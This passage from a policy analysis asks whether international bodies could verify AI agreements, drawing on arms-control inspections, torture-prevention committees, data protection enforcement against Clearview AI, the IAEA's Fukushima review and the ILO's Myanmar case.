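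The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for the argument that reciprocity leads states to accept inspectors. A state that secretly develops a pathogen endangers all the others, yet the convention has no formal inspection process. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the outside world learned about from defectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. A member can still complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed.

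*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements out of 100 on the strength of their verification, based on factors such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, while START I, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored 58.69. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest. The paper attributes the highest scores more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons, because the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other.

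These scores are rough, since the researchers chose the weights. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35 even though it lets members inspect any station on the continent at any time. But the finding about symmetry fits the reciprocity argument, and it suggests that states need something comparable to open to one another as well as a common danger.

### How much access is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even rivals with equal arsenals often refuse inspections. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. A deal can last only if cheating does not pay:

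δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor for future payoffs, which is just below 1.

Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If λ is 10%, monitoring has to catch about 44% of secret rounds to deter cheating. If λ rises to 15%, it has to catch about 76%. Better algorithms would raise λ for a hidden AI project, so inspectors would need deeper access to deter cheating as well as before.

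Deeper access also reveals other secrets. A state will refuse inspectors if they would learn so much that its rival would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow them. Iran gives a similar reason today.

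When negotiating the 1987 treaty that banned the superpowers' intermediate-range land-based missiles, the Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Thirty American inspectors lived beside that factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, for thirteen years, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

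### Which AI prohibitions are reciprocal?

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes regulating AI's domestic uses, which he considers feasible and already under way, from regulating frontier development. His distinction closely matches the one between non-reciprocal and reciprocal duties, though not exactly, because some uses of AI cross borders.

| Harm | Who gets hurt | Can they detect and trace it? | Do their governments have a reason to want inspectors abroad? |
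| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden dangerous model (Case B) | Potentially people in every country | Not until it does damage | Yes |
| Travel score (Case A) | The state's own residents | Only partly | No |
| Surveillance tools sold abroad | Mostly the buyer's residents | Rarely | Seldom, unless the buyer spies across borders |
| Manipulation of foreign voters | Another country's voters and institutions | Rarely | Yes, unless they benefited from it |

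Catastrophic-risk prohibitions fit the reciprocity argument best, though less neatly than nuclear weapons do. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI system that nobody controls is useful to no one, so a government convinced of the danger has some reason to hold back even if its rivals do not. Governments are most tempted to cheat if they think the danger is exaggerated or believe their own engineers can contain it.

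Reciprocity is also uneven for AI. The United States and China each have laboratories the other would like to inspect. Most other governments have an interest in inspecting those laboratories but no frontier developers of their own to open in exchange. They could use market access as leverage, as Macron suggested, and a few have something else to offer, such as the Netherlands' supply of the machines that make advanced chips.

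Selling surveillance technology abroad is mostly not reciprocal. The seller's companies earn money, the buyer's police get the tool, and the people watched live under the buyer's government. Other governments have more at stake when a customer spies on foreigners. In November 2021 the United States blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli company whose customers had used its Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents, and a month later reporters revealed that somebody had used Pegasus to hack the phones of American officials working in Uganda. Governments are more likely to share export records for such tools than to let anyone inspect the buyer's police. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states coordinate export controls, has covered some surveillance equipment since 2013, but each member decides on its own licences.

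On Dai's two questions, AI-enabled foreign election manipulation looks more like nuclear proliferation than like a human rights abuse. Voters rarely know that a campaign is fake or who is behind it, and their government usually wants to stop it, though a government that benefits from the campaign may not. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise leader, Călin Georgescu. If he had taken office, his government would have had little reason to ask for an investigation.

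Even a government that wants human rights inspectors in other countries would have to let them examine its own intelligence services in return, and few would agree. A supervisor would have more success examining the records of social media platforms and AI companies.

### When one model does both

The hardest case is a single model that serves a banned use and also has a dangerous capability. Suppose a country's security police use a frontier model to sort intercepted messages, and the same model can write software capable of shutting down a foreign power grid. Other governments would want inspectors to test its hacking ability, but inspectors with full access would also see what the police ask it to do. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskiest for a state when the capability being limited sits alongside other secrets, particularly about its internal security. Similarly, according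 to an article in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, each additional assurance about AI may expose valuable information, so solving one verification problem can make another worse.

The AI equivalent of the missile sensor would be a test on a copy of the model in a sealed facility, without its users' records. Inspectors could then measure the model's hacking ability without learning anything about the police. States would probably accept this inspection because it excludes users' queries, targets and orders, which weapons inspectors have to promise not to look at. But a rights investigator needs those records to check compliance with a use ban.

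### What this predicts for a supervisor of both

A single inspectorate with full powers over both safety and human rights duties would therefore face more resistance than one confined to dangerous models. Governments that rely on AI surveillance would have a reason to keep its inspectors out of data centres altogether, and democracies with secretive intelligence agencies would also be somewhat reluctant to admit them. Adding human rights to the inspectors' mandate could lead rival states to refuse safety inspections they would otherwise have accepted.

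If states created a combined body, they would probably spend most of its money on the duties that protect them from one another. Its human rights work would then depend on residents and campaigners, as Dai's account implies. The International Labour Organization (ILO), where worker and employer representatives sit alongside governments, shows that giving such groups a formal role can help. According to Dai, states have submitted more than 80% of the reports due to the ILO every year except during the Second World War, a far better record than under the main human rights treaties.

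Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual computing patterns should trigger inspections automatically, because challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. Under a use ban, a resident's complaint could likewise open a case without any government's approval.

The prediction assumes that states weigh each duty separately, but negotiators can trade one for another. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments in a package that also recognised Europe's post-war borders, but it did not accept human rights inspectors. Soviet citizens formed the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor compliance themselves, and they prepared 26 documents for the first review conference in 1977 and 138 for the second in 1980. The authorities imprisoned many of the group's members, and those still free disbanded it in 1982.

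## Could a human rights body gain the power to inspect?

In 1987 the Council of Europe opened a treaty that lets human rights inspectors enter any police cell in the countries that join it. Russia joined in 1998, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. Inspectors made 30 visits to Russia up to 2021 and saw more than 450 places of detention, including some in Chechnya during and after the war, according to UNN's *There will be no more monitoring of prisoners*. Human rights bodies can therefore hold powers of entry, and even governments with a lot to hide have granted them. It is less clear whether such powers would work on software, or on a company in another country.

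### The torture inspectors

The treaty created the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), made up of independent experts, one for each member state. They visit prisons, police stations, immigration centres and psychiatric hospitals to prevent ill-treatment. The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002) sets out how a visit works:

1. The CPT tells the government that it intends to visit. From then on it may enter any place of detention at any time.
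2. Its members interview detainees in private and talk to anyone else who may have useful information. They can bring outside experts, though the government may exceptionally refuse a particular person.
3. The government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds such as national defence or an urgent interrogation. It must then negotiate another way for the CPT to do its work, for example by moving a detainee to a place where the members can see him.
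4. The CPT sends the government a confidential report, which it publishes only if the government asks.
5. If the government will not cooperate or improve matters, the CPT can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote. It has no other sanction.

The CPT has made only about a dozen such statements in more than 35 years. One of them, in July 2024, criticised Azerbaijan for failing to cooperate. In autumn 2025 a CPT delegation returned to the country and visited 15 police stations, prisons and hospitals. Public criticism did not end the committee's access, though this doesn't prove that the statement changed how Azerbaijan treats prisoners.

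The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture does the same job for states that have joined the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002). Its 25 members choose which places to visit and whom to interview. A government can postpone a visit to a particular place for urgent reasons such as a riot, but declaring a state of emergency is not enough by itself. Officials may not punish anyone for giving the Subcommittee information, whether true or false. An AI treaty would need the same rule to protect a police clerk who explains how the travel score in Case A works.

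| | CPT | UN Subcommittee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States covered | 46 | 96 |
| Visits in 2025 | 22, in 20 countries | 4, out of 8 planned |
| Reports made public by the end of 2025 | All but 23 of the 518 sent to current members | 58 of 95 |
| Last resort | Public statement by the CPT | Public statement, or publication of the report, by the Committee against Torture |

The CPT figures come from the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), and most of the Subcommittee's come from UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). The Subcommittee's four delegations, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, interviewed more than 900 people in over 100 places, but at four visits a year the Subcommittee would take 24 years to reach all 96 states once. France ratified the protocol in 2008 and received its first visit in May 2026, according to Scoop's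 *UN Torture Prevention Body To Make First Visit To Places Of Detention* (2026).

The UN's funding crisis caused the shortfall, and it hurts inspectors more than the committees that review reports. Those committees have moved some of their work online, but TB-Net, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out in *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) that a cancelled prison visit can't be made up online. By contrast, pandemic recovery money and a German contribution paid for four extra CPT visits in 2025, helping the CPT reach a record total with a secretariat of 28 people.

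### A national inspectorate in every state

The UN protocol requires each state to set up its own independent inspectorate, called a national preventive mechanism, within a year of joining, so the Subcommittee does not have to inspect the world's prisons alone. The inspectorate must have access to every place of detention, private interviews with detainees, the money it needs, and the right to contact the Subcommittee directly. The Subcommittee trains and advises these inspectorates, and uses its own visits to check whether they do their work.

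National bodies do nearly all the inspecting. Austria's inspectors made 423 visits in 2025, almost all unannounced, according to the Austrian Ombudsman's Office's *Ombudsman's Office submits human rights report to the United Nations*. That is roughly four times the number of places the Subcommittee's delegations saw worldwide. The weakness is that a government must create and fund the body that will criticise it. The Subcommittee complained in April 2026 that many states had made no effort to do so. It also found that human rights commissions with broad mandates struggle to fit in prison inspections.

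This design would suit rights-based use bans well. A national inspectorate could examine police systems every year, and a small international team could check its work and step in when it is weak or captured. Britain is planning something like the national inspectorate. In November 2026 its government said it would create an independent body to monitor police use of face recognition and enforce standards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In Case A, though, the government that runs the travel score would also choose the national inspectors, so residents would depend heavily on the international team.

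Neither torture committee could take on Case A under its present treaty, because a person who cannot buy a train ticket is not in detention. The technical work would also differ, because a doctor can see bruises days after a beating, but an official can change a database in seconds. AI inspectors would need the power to freeze records before they arrive, which inspectors under the torture treaties do not need.

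### Rights supervisors with technical powers

Data protection authorities come closer to what AI inspectors would need. They are independent regulators that enforce people's rights over their personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right and requires an independent authority to supervise it, though most companies think of these authorities as business regulators.

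Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an authority can order a company or public office to hand over information, enter its premises, and access its data and the equipment that processes it. It can also ban the processing, order deletion, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU directive covers the police and gives authorities fewer powers, but they can still access the data and ban its use. In an EU country, the authority in Case A could therefore demand the logs showing whether the cameras feed the score, while the Human Rights Committee could only ask the government for them. However, national security lies outside EU law, so a government could invoke it to avoid these powers, as it can to avoid the Council of Europe's AI convention.

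Data protection authorities do act against their own governments. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its processing of biometric data, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. But the 13 site visits it made that year were very different from searching a data centre. They were to places such as restaurants, doctors' surgeries and solicitors' offices that had ignored people's requests.

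Delay can also be a problem. In March 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner announced that she wanted to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. She had to wait four days for a court warrant, long enough for anyone inside to delete files. Parliament strengthened her powers later that year.

### What happened to Clearview AI

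The decisions against Clearview AI show that a rights regulator can establish a lot about an AI system, yet its findings may have little effect. Clearview, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. Its software converts each face into a string of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system looks for faces in the database with similar numbers and returns the matching photos with information that helps identify the person.

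The Dutch authority opened an investigation on its own initiative and also received complaints from people whose requests Clearview had ignored. In May 2024 it fined the company €30.5 million. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) sets out the reasoning. The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU that processes data about people inside it, particularly if it monitors their behaviour. Clearview had gathered more than 30 billion photos without a legal basis, since its business interest did not outweigh the rights of the people in them. It had also processed biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects, and failed to tell people what it held. According to a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, Clearview had also failed to appoint a required representative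 in the EU.

The authority also issued four orders to end the violations, backed by up to €5.1 million in further penalties. Clearview did not object, so it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. It also continued the violations, which the Dutch authority treated as deliberate because Clearview already knew of decisions against it elsewhere in the EU.

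France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added a further penalty in 2023. After the first fine, the chief executive argued that EU privacy law did not apply to Clearview because it had neither customers nor offices in France, Fortune (2024) reported. The fines against Clearview in four EU countries total nearly €100 million, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025). The privacy group noyb says Clearview has ignored them, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives could be personally liable. This might work better than another fine because it could make travel risky for executives.

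In Britain the dispute is still about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, a tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to fine it, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026, and there is no reported judgment yet. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Clearview's opponent Privacy International, the company also argues that British law does not cover processing it does for foreign governments. Privacy International replies that only states can claim state immunity, not their private contractors.

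A combined AI regime should state in its text whether working for a foreign police force exempts a company from the rules. If such work did, most sellers of surveillance technology would be exempt. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that 190 of Clearview's 236 clients are police, federal investigators or military bodies. The company also says the British order to delete data could end its business, so it evidently takes the order more seriously than the fine.

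Regulators have done better against targets within their reach. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview without proper authorisation. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object. Clearview says it has no customers in Europe, so it has less reason to comply than OpenAI, which wanted Italian customers.

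Even companies with large European offices can take years to pay. The Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on technology companies, but had collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, by September 2026. A court must confirm each fine before it is due (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026), and companies appeal. A supervisor of use bans should therefore rely mainly on orders to stop, addressed to the police force or ministry that uses the system, because those bodies can't move abroad.

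### Convention 108+

Data protection also has an international treaty that could provide the upper layer. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, of 1981, has 55 parties, including non-European countries such as Argentina, Senegal and Uruguay, but not the United States or China. In 2018 the members adopted a protocol to modernise the treaty, and the updated version is known as Convention 108+.

The updated treaty would give a person the right not to face a significant decision made purely by a machine without having their views considered, and the right to learn the reasoning behind the decision. The resident in Case A could use both rights. The treaty would also give the convention's committee of state representatives some supervisory power. Each party would have to let the committee evaluate whether its measures work, and the committee could recommend changes to a party that does not comply.

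The committee would evaluate states, though, rather than inspect their systems. It would have no right to enter a police data centre or read its software, and would depend on national authorities for that. A party may also exempt national security and defence from the evaluation where this is necessary and proportionate. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and was still several short in 2025, seven years after it opened for signature. The delay is discouraging because most of the governments concerned already apply the stricter GDPR.

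### What a rights body would need

To inspect AI systems, a human rights body would need four things that no UN committee has.

A human rights body would need engineers on its permanent staff. Both torture treaties allow outside experts to join a visit, and there is a roster of them under the UN protocol, so the body could start by borrowing experts. But someone has to write the requests for logs and work out whether the answers are complete, and a volunteer who comes for ten days cannot do that.

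A human rights body would need a secure way to handle the material it inspects. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, including some at OHCHR, and the public learned of it only the following year, when journalists obtained an internal report. Hackers would have reason to steal a database of faces, and the files would also identify the residents who had complained. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining systems on the owner's premises and taking away only their notes and a sealed copy of the logs.

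Human rights treaties bind states, so the treaty would have to require each state to pass a law making companies keep records, answer questions and admit inspectors, with a penalty for refusing. Clearview's case suggests that the law in the country where the company has its headquarters matters most.

Finally, it would need its own budget. No such body exists, so any figure is a guess, but an estimate for use bans alone might look like this:

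| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 100 people at €180,000 each, including about 40 engineers | €18 million |
| Visits | 60 at €100,000 each | €6 million |
| Secure computing and a laboratory | Enough to analyse logs and test copies of systems | €6 million |
| Total | | €30 million |

Sixty visits is almost three times as many as the CPT made in its record year. The total cost could easily be off by a third either way, mostly because engineers' salaries are hard to predict. It is only about a sixth of what the IAEA spends on safeguards, but it would be a heavy burden for OHCHR in its present state.

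### Could it test frontier models?

Data protection authorities already examine the companies that build frontier models. The Irish authority is investigating whether X lawfully used people's public posts to train its Grok model. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so an authority may have to judge how likely it is that someone could extract that data by querying the model. Doing this properly requires technical testing, in which testers attack the model to see what data comes out.

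But testing for catastrophic risk takes different skills. Checking whether a model leaks a patient's address requires privacy engineers, while checking whether it helps a novice make a pathogen requires biologists, and probably secret government information about which steps are hardest. Governments are unlikely to share that information with a body that hears complaints from the public and works closely with campaigners. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has such help, has cost about £66 million a year, more than twice the whole estimate above.

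A human rights body could, in principle, hire biologists too. Britain's institute started from almost nothing in 2023, and the Human Rights Committee's reading of the right to life would give the work a legal basis. But the result would be a new technical agency inside a human rights organisation, sharing little with the rest of it except a name and a budget. Governments' reluctance to admit human rights investigators would also carry over to the agency's safety work.

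A rights body would still be useful in Case B. Its investigators know how to interview people who fear reprisals, so they could help take a statement from the engineer who knows about the hidden run. If the regime restricted research, a rights body could also hear a scientist's complaint that the restriction went too far.

### Three objections

Some governments will say that an inspecting rights body would duplicate existing regulators. Europe already has the CPT, the Subcommittee and national inspectorates looking at the same prisons, and in AI it has data protection authorities and new regulators under the AI Act. Under its treaty, the CPT does not go to places that the Red Cross effectively and regularly visits under the Geneva Conventions. An AI body could likewise skip any system that an independent national authority had recently inspected and reported on. In countries where no authority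 can inspect the police or security services, it would duplicate no one's work. The objection is much stronger for frontier models, because few people can test them and several institutes are already competing for those people.

A more serious worry is that inspection would destroy trust. Torture inspectors get in partly because they promise discretion, and the CPT describes its role as helping states rather than condemning them. If the same people could expose a government or rule against it, officials might stop talking to them. Russia's record seems to support this view. It allowed 30 visits under a promise of confidentiality and released only four of the 27 reports.

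The other members' record suggests the opposite. Over 95% of the CPT's reports to them are public, including 27 of the 34 on Türkiye. Twenty states have now agreed in advance to publish every report, with Britain and Latvia joining in early 2026. Many of these governments had embarrassingly poor prisons, yet they kept letting inspectors in. Confidentiality probably helps inspectors gain access at first, but it need not be permanent. A treaty could give a government six months to respond to a report on its AI systems, then require the report to be published without personal data or details that would help a hacker. It could also separate the inspectors from the panel that decides complaints, as the UN separates the Subcommittee from the Committee against Torture. Residents would then need a rule allowing the panel to use the published report as evidence.

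The most immediate objection is the lack of money. A body that cannot afford to send delegations to eight countries a year cannot hire engineers, and new duties on the same budget would mean fewer prison visits. Any AI inspectorate should therefore have separate funds. The EU, for example, charges the largest online platforms an annual fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Many AI developers make losses and would pay nothing under that cap, so a fee based on revenue or computing power would be more reliable. The treaty would have to fix the formula in advance, or the companies could bargain with their inspector over its budget.

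Recruiting experts would be difficult even with enough money. In October 2026 states were due to elect 13 of the Subcommittee's 25 members, but by mid-July they had nominated only six people, four of them already serving, according to GQUAL's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026). An AI body would need rarer skills than the Subcommittee does, so it should recruit its experts by open competition instead of waiting for governments to nominate them.

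## Could a technical agency judge violations of rights?

A technical agency would have the opposite recruitment problem. It would already have engineers who can examine a police database, but it would need to recruit lawyers who can judge whether the police were entitled to build it. The lawyers' workload would depend on how many questions about compliance with a use ban the engineers could answer by measurement.

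With access to the servers in Case A, engineers could find out whether the cameras feed the travel score, what data the system keeps, how often it mistakes one person for another, whether it does so more often for some groups, and whom it has flagged. They could also detect whether the government had lied about any of this. But they could not tell from the servers whether the travel score was a justified way to prevent crime.

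### The test for limits on rights

States may limit privacy and freedom of movement for good reasons. Courts and human rights committees decide whether a limit is acceptable with roughly the same three-step test:

1. Legality: a public law must authorise the interference, and it must be precise enough for people to foresee how it might affect them and for officials to know where their powers stop.
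2. Legitimate aim: the interference must serve a recognised purpose, such as public safety.
3. Necessity and proportionality: the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 27 (1999), on freedom of movement, divides this step into three. The measure must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least intrusive means of doing so, and it must be proportionate to the interest it protects.

An outright ban makes some of this work unnecessary because the negotiators have already weighed the competing interests. But bans tend to have exceptions. For example, the EU lets police use live face recognition in public to look for trafficking victims or prevent an imminent terrorist attack, but only where the use is necessary and proportionate. Anyone who supervises such a ban has to apply that test.

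### One railway station

Suppose that a city's police scan faces at the main railway station, where 100,000 people pass the cameras on an average day. The numbers here are invented. The police have a watchlist of 2,000 people, of whom 400 are suspected of violent crimes and 1,600 have unpaid fines. Fifty people on the list pass through the station each day, including ten who are suspected of violent crimes.

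The software recognises 90% of the listed people who pass, so it finds 45 of the 50 each day. It also wrongly matches 0.1% of the about 100,000 other people who pass, or 100 a day. The police therefore get 145 alerts a day, and 69% of them are wrong, because so few of the people who pass are on the list.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. If a fifth of the passengers belong to an ethnic minority, and the software wrongly matches 0.3% of them but 0.05% of everyone else, the minority accounts for 60 of every 100 wrong matches.

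Engineers could also test alternatives, such as a shorter list. The software compares each face with every entry, so the number of wrong matches is roughly proportional to the length of the list. If the list held only the 400 violent suspects, the police would still find the same nine a day but wrongly match about 20 people instead of 100.

| Step | What engineers can measure | What somebody has to judge |
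| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | Whether the system does what the law describes | Whether the law is clear enough and limits police discretion |
| Legitimate aim | Whom the police actually put on the list | Whether collecting fines can justify scanning a crowd |
| Ability to achieve the aim | The system finds 45 of 50 listed people | Whether finding them makes anyone safer |
| Least intrusive means | The short list finds the same nine violent suspects with 80 fewer wrong matches | Whether the fines matter enough to keep 1,600 more names |
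| Proportionality | 100,000 scans and 100 wrong matches a day | Whether the arrests are worth that |

Without the measurements, a judge would have to guess whether a shorter list would be enough. But two reasonable judges could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the last row. Perfect accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either. In Glukhin's case, the Moscow police found the right man, and the European Court of Human Rights still ruled against Russia.

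In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police, who had scanned the face of a civil liberties campaigner, Ed Bridges, in Cardiff. The judges accepted that the interference with his privacy was proportionate, but found it unlawful because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. They also held that the police had breached their equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. A technical agency could have tested the software for bias, but it could not have found the problem with the rules that way.

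### Fukushima's treated water

The IAEA has been involved in a dispute that mixed these two kinds of question. After the 2011 reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had to store water contaminated by the damaged reactors, and by 2023 it had about 1.33 million cubic metres in tanks. Its treatment system, ALPS, removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it into the Pacific.

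UN human rights experts objected before the IAEA reviewed the plan. In March 2021 they warned that releasing the water could not be an acceptable solution, according to a statement on Scoop (2021). When Japan chose to release it in April, three special rapporteurs said the release would pose considerable risks to human rights in Japan and abroad, UN News reported.

Japan decided to discharge treated water from Fukushima before it asked the IAEA for a review. It asked only whether the planned discharge met international safety standards, which the agency itself publishes. The IAEA's Statute lets it apply those standards to a state's activities at that state's request. Its task force included independent experts from eleven countries, among them China, South Korea and the Marshall Islands. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with the standards and would have a negligible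 radiological impact on people and the environment. In his foreword to the report, Director General Grossi called the release a national decision and the report "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy" (IAEA 2023). TEPCO began releasing the water that August.

In March 2025 six special rapporteurs wrote to Japan's government about the discharge, without any request from it. Their *Joint Communication from Special Procedures* (2025) was mostly about matters that the IAEA had not reviewed. They asked whether anyone had carried out a justification assessment, which weighs a project's benefits to society against its harms. The IAEA had left that assessment to Japan because the government decided on the discharge before it requested a review. The rapporteurs objected that the government would be assessing its own decision. They also asked about less harmful alternatives, such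 as using the water to make concrete, and about consultation and remedies for people who lost their livelihoods.

The two bodies did not contradict each other on these points. A discharge can meet radiological safety standards and still violate affected people's right to take part in the decision. It can also ruin fishers whose catch is safe to eat.

The rapporteurs did dispute some of the science. They considered some of the IAEA's standards outdated and its report unsuitable as a scientific endorsement, though they added that they did not wish to prejudge the allegations. Parts of their case were weak. They complained that TEPCO's 2021 assessment used weather data for 2014 to 2019 and ignored storms. The Government of Japan's *Response to the Joint Communication from Special Rapporteurs* (2025) says that the assessment the IAEA reviewed used data up to 2020, included typhoons, and estimated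 doses for infants and small children as well as adults. The rapporteurs have no laboratory, so they were badly placed to argue about this. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the IAEA had carried out five review missions between the start of the discharge and December 2025, and in April 2026 it again found nothing inconsistent with its standards.

Japan's answers to the questions about rights were weaker. When the rapporteurs asked about remedies, including for damaged livelihoods, the Government of Japan replied that the water met safety standards and described the IAEA's reviews. It apparently treated the safety finding as an answer to this question too. But the fishers' main problem was that customers avoided their fish. China and Russia had banned Japanese seafood, and Japan's seafood exports fell by 17% in 2023, according to the rapporteurs. Japan had set up funds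 worth 80 billion yen to support its fishing industry, but oddly its reply did not mention them.

Japan had a better answer on consultation. Its ministries heard 43 representatives of 29 organisations before the decision, and officials have held more than 1,900 meetings since. Local people could still reasonably say that nobody had given them a choice. When Grossi visited Fukushima in July 2023, the head of its fishing cooperatives told him that the project was going ahead despite opposition. Grossi conceded that the reality of people's lives might differ from graphs and statistics, according to TRT World's *IAEA chief reassures Fukushima residents on water release plan*. *Three years on, Fukushima's fishers still deal with impact of treated water* (Amoroso, 2026) reports that, three years after the first release, an official of the cooperatives still found it hard to remove the stigma from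 the region's fish.

The IAEA did not keep entirely to technical review. Japan's reply to the question about justification cited an interview in which Grossi said there were no better alternatives. Grossi's remark went well beyond a review of safety standards and doesn't fit with his foreword.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A government could ask a technical agency to check the error rates of the cameras at a railway station, get a good result, and cite it whenever a passenger complained about being scanned. To prevent this, the agency would need the power to choose its own questions and a duty to publish, with every finding, a list of what it had not examined.

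### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization offers the strongest evidence that a specialised agency can judge violations of rights. It has set technical standards for work since 1919, including limits on exposure to radiation and dangerous chemicals. It also judges whether states respect workers' rights, such as the freedom to join a union and freedom from forced labour. In 2022 its members added a safe and healthy workplace to the rights they count as fundamental, so some of its technical standards now concern a fundamental right.

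The International Labour Organization (ILO) leaves inspections to states, unlike the IAEA, which sends its own inspectors. The ILO's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947 requires states that ratify it to employ inspectors who can enter workplaces without notice. At the ILO's annual Conference, each country has four votes: two for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers. Employer and worker delegates can vote against their own governments.

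The ILO supervises the conventions that states have ratified as follows:

1. Governments report every three years on the most important conventions and every six years on the others. They must send copies to unions and employers' organisations, which can add their own comments.
2. A committee of 20 independent jurists reads the reports and comments, and publishes its view of where a state falls short.
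3. Each June a committee of governments, employers and workers picks about two dozen serious cases and questions those governments in public.
4. Between reports, a union or an employers' organisation can file a complaint called a representation. A Conference delegate or another state that has ratified the same convention can file a more formal complaint, which may lead the ILO's Governing Body to appoint a commission of inquiry.
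5. A government has three months to accept the commission's recommendations or go to the International Court of Justice. If it does not carry them out, the Governing Body can ask the Conference to act under Article 33 of the ILO's constitution.

A separate committee has heard complaints about union rights since 1951, even against states that have not ratified the relevant conventions. Together, these procedures cover all five functions of supervision.

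The ILO's best-known case concerned Myanmar, where the army made villagers carry supplies and build roads. In June 1996, 25 worker delegates filed a complaint under the Forced Labour Convention, which the country had ratified in 1955. The military government refused to admit the commission of inquiry, so its three members interviewed refugees and other witnesses in neighbouring countries. In 1998 they found that forced labour was widespread and systematic. The government did not stop it, and in 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time. It recommended that governments, employers and unions review their relations with Myanmar to check whether those relations were helping the practice continue.

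The pressure had some effect. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002, and in 2007 it agreed that victims could complain to that officer without punishment. This promise was important because a court had convicted three people of treason in 2003, partly for contacts with the ILO. A 2012 law made forced labour a crime and repealed the colonial statutes that had permitted it. The Conference lifted its last restrictions in 2013.

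The case has serious limits as evidence, though. The change took 16 years, and by 2012 Myanmar's rulers were opening up the country and wanted an end to Western sanctions. Some of those sanctions rested partly on the ILO's findings, so the ILO probably deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much. After the army seized power again in 2021, a second commission of inquiry, which also could not enter the country, found that soldiers were using forced labour. The Conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar again in 2025.

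The first commission got enough evidence from refugees who described being forced to carry army supplies, and it needed no measurements. An AI supervisor could not rely on testimony as much, because people often don't know that a system has scanned or scored them. It would need both ILO-style judges and engineers, whom the ILO never had to employ for this purpose.

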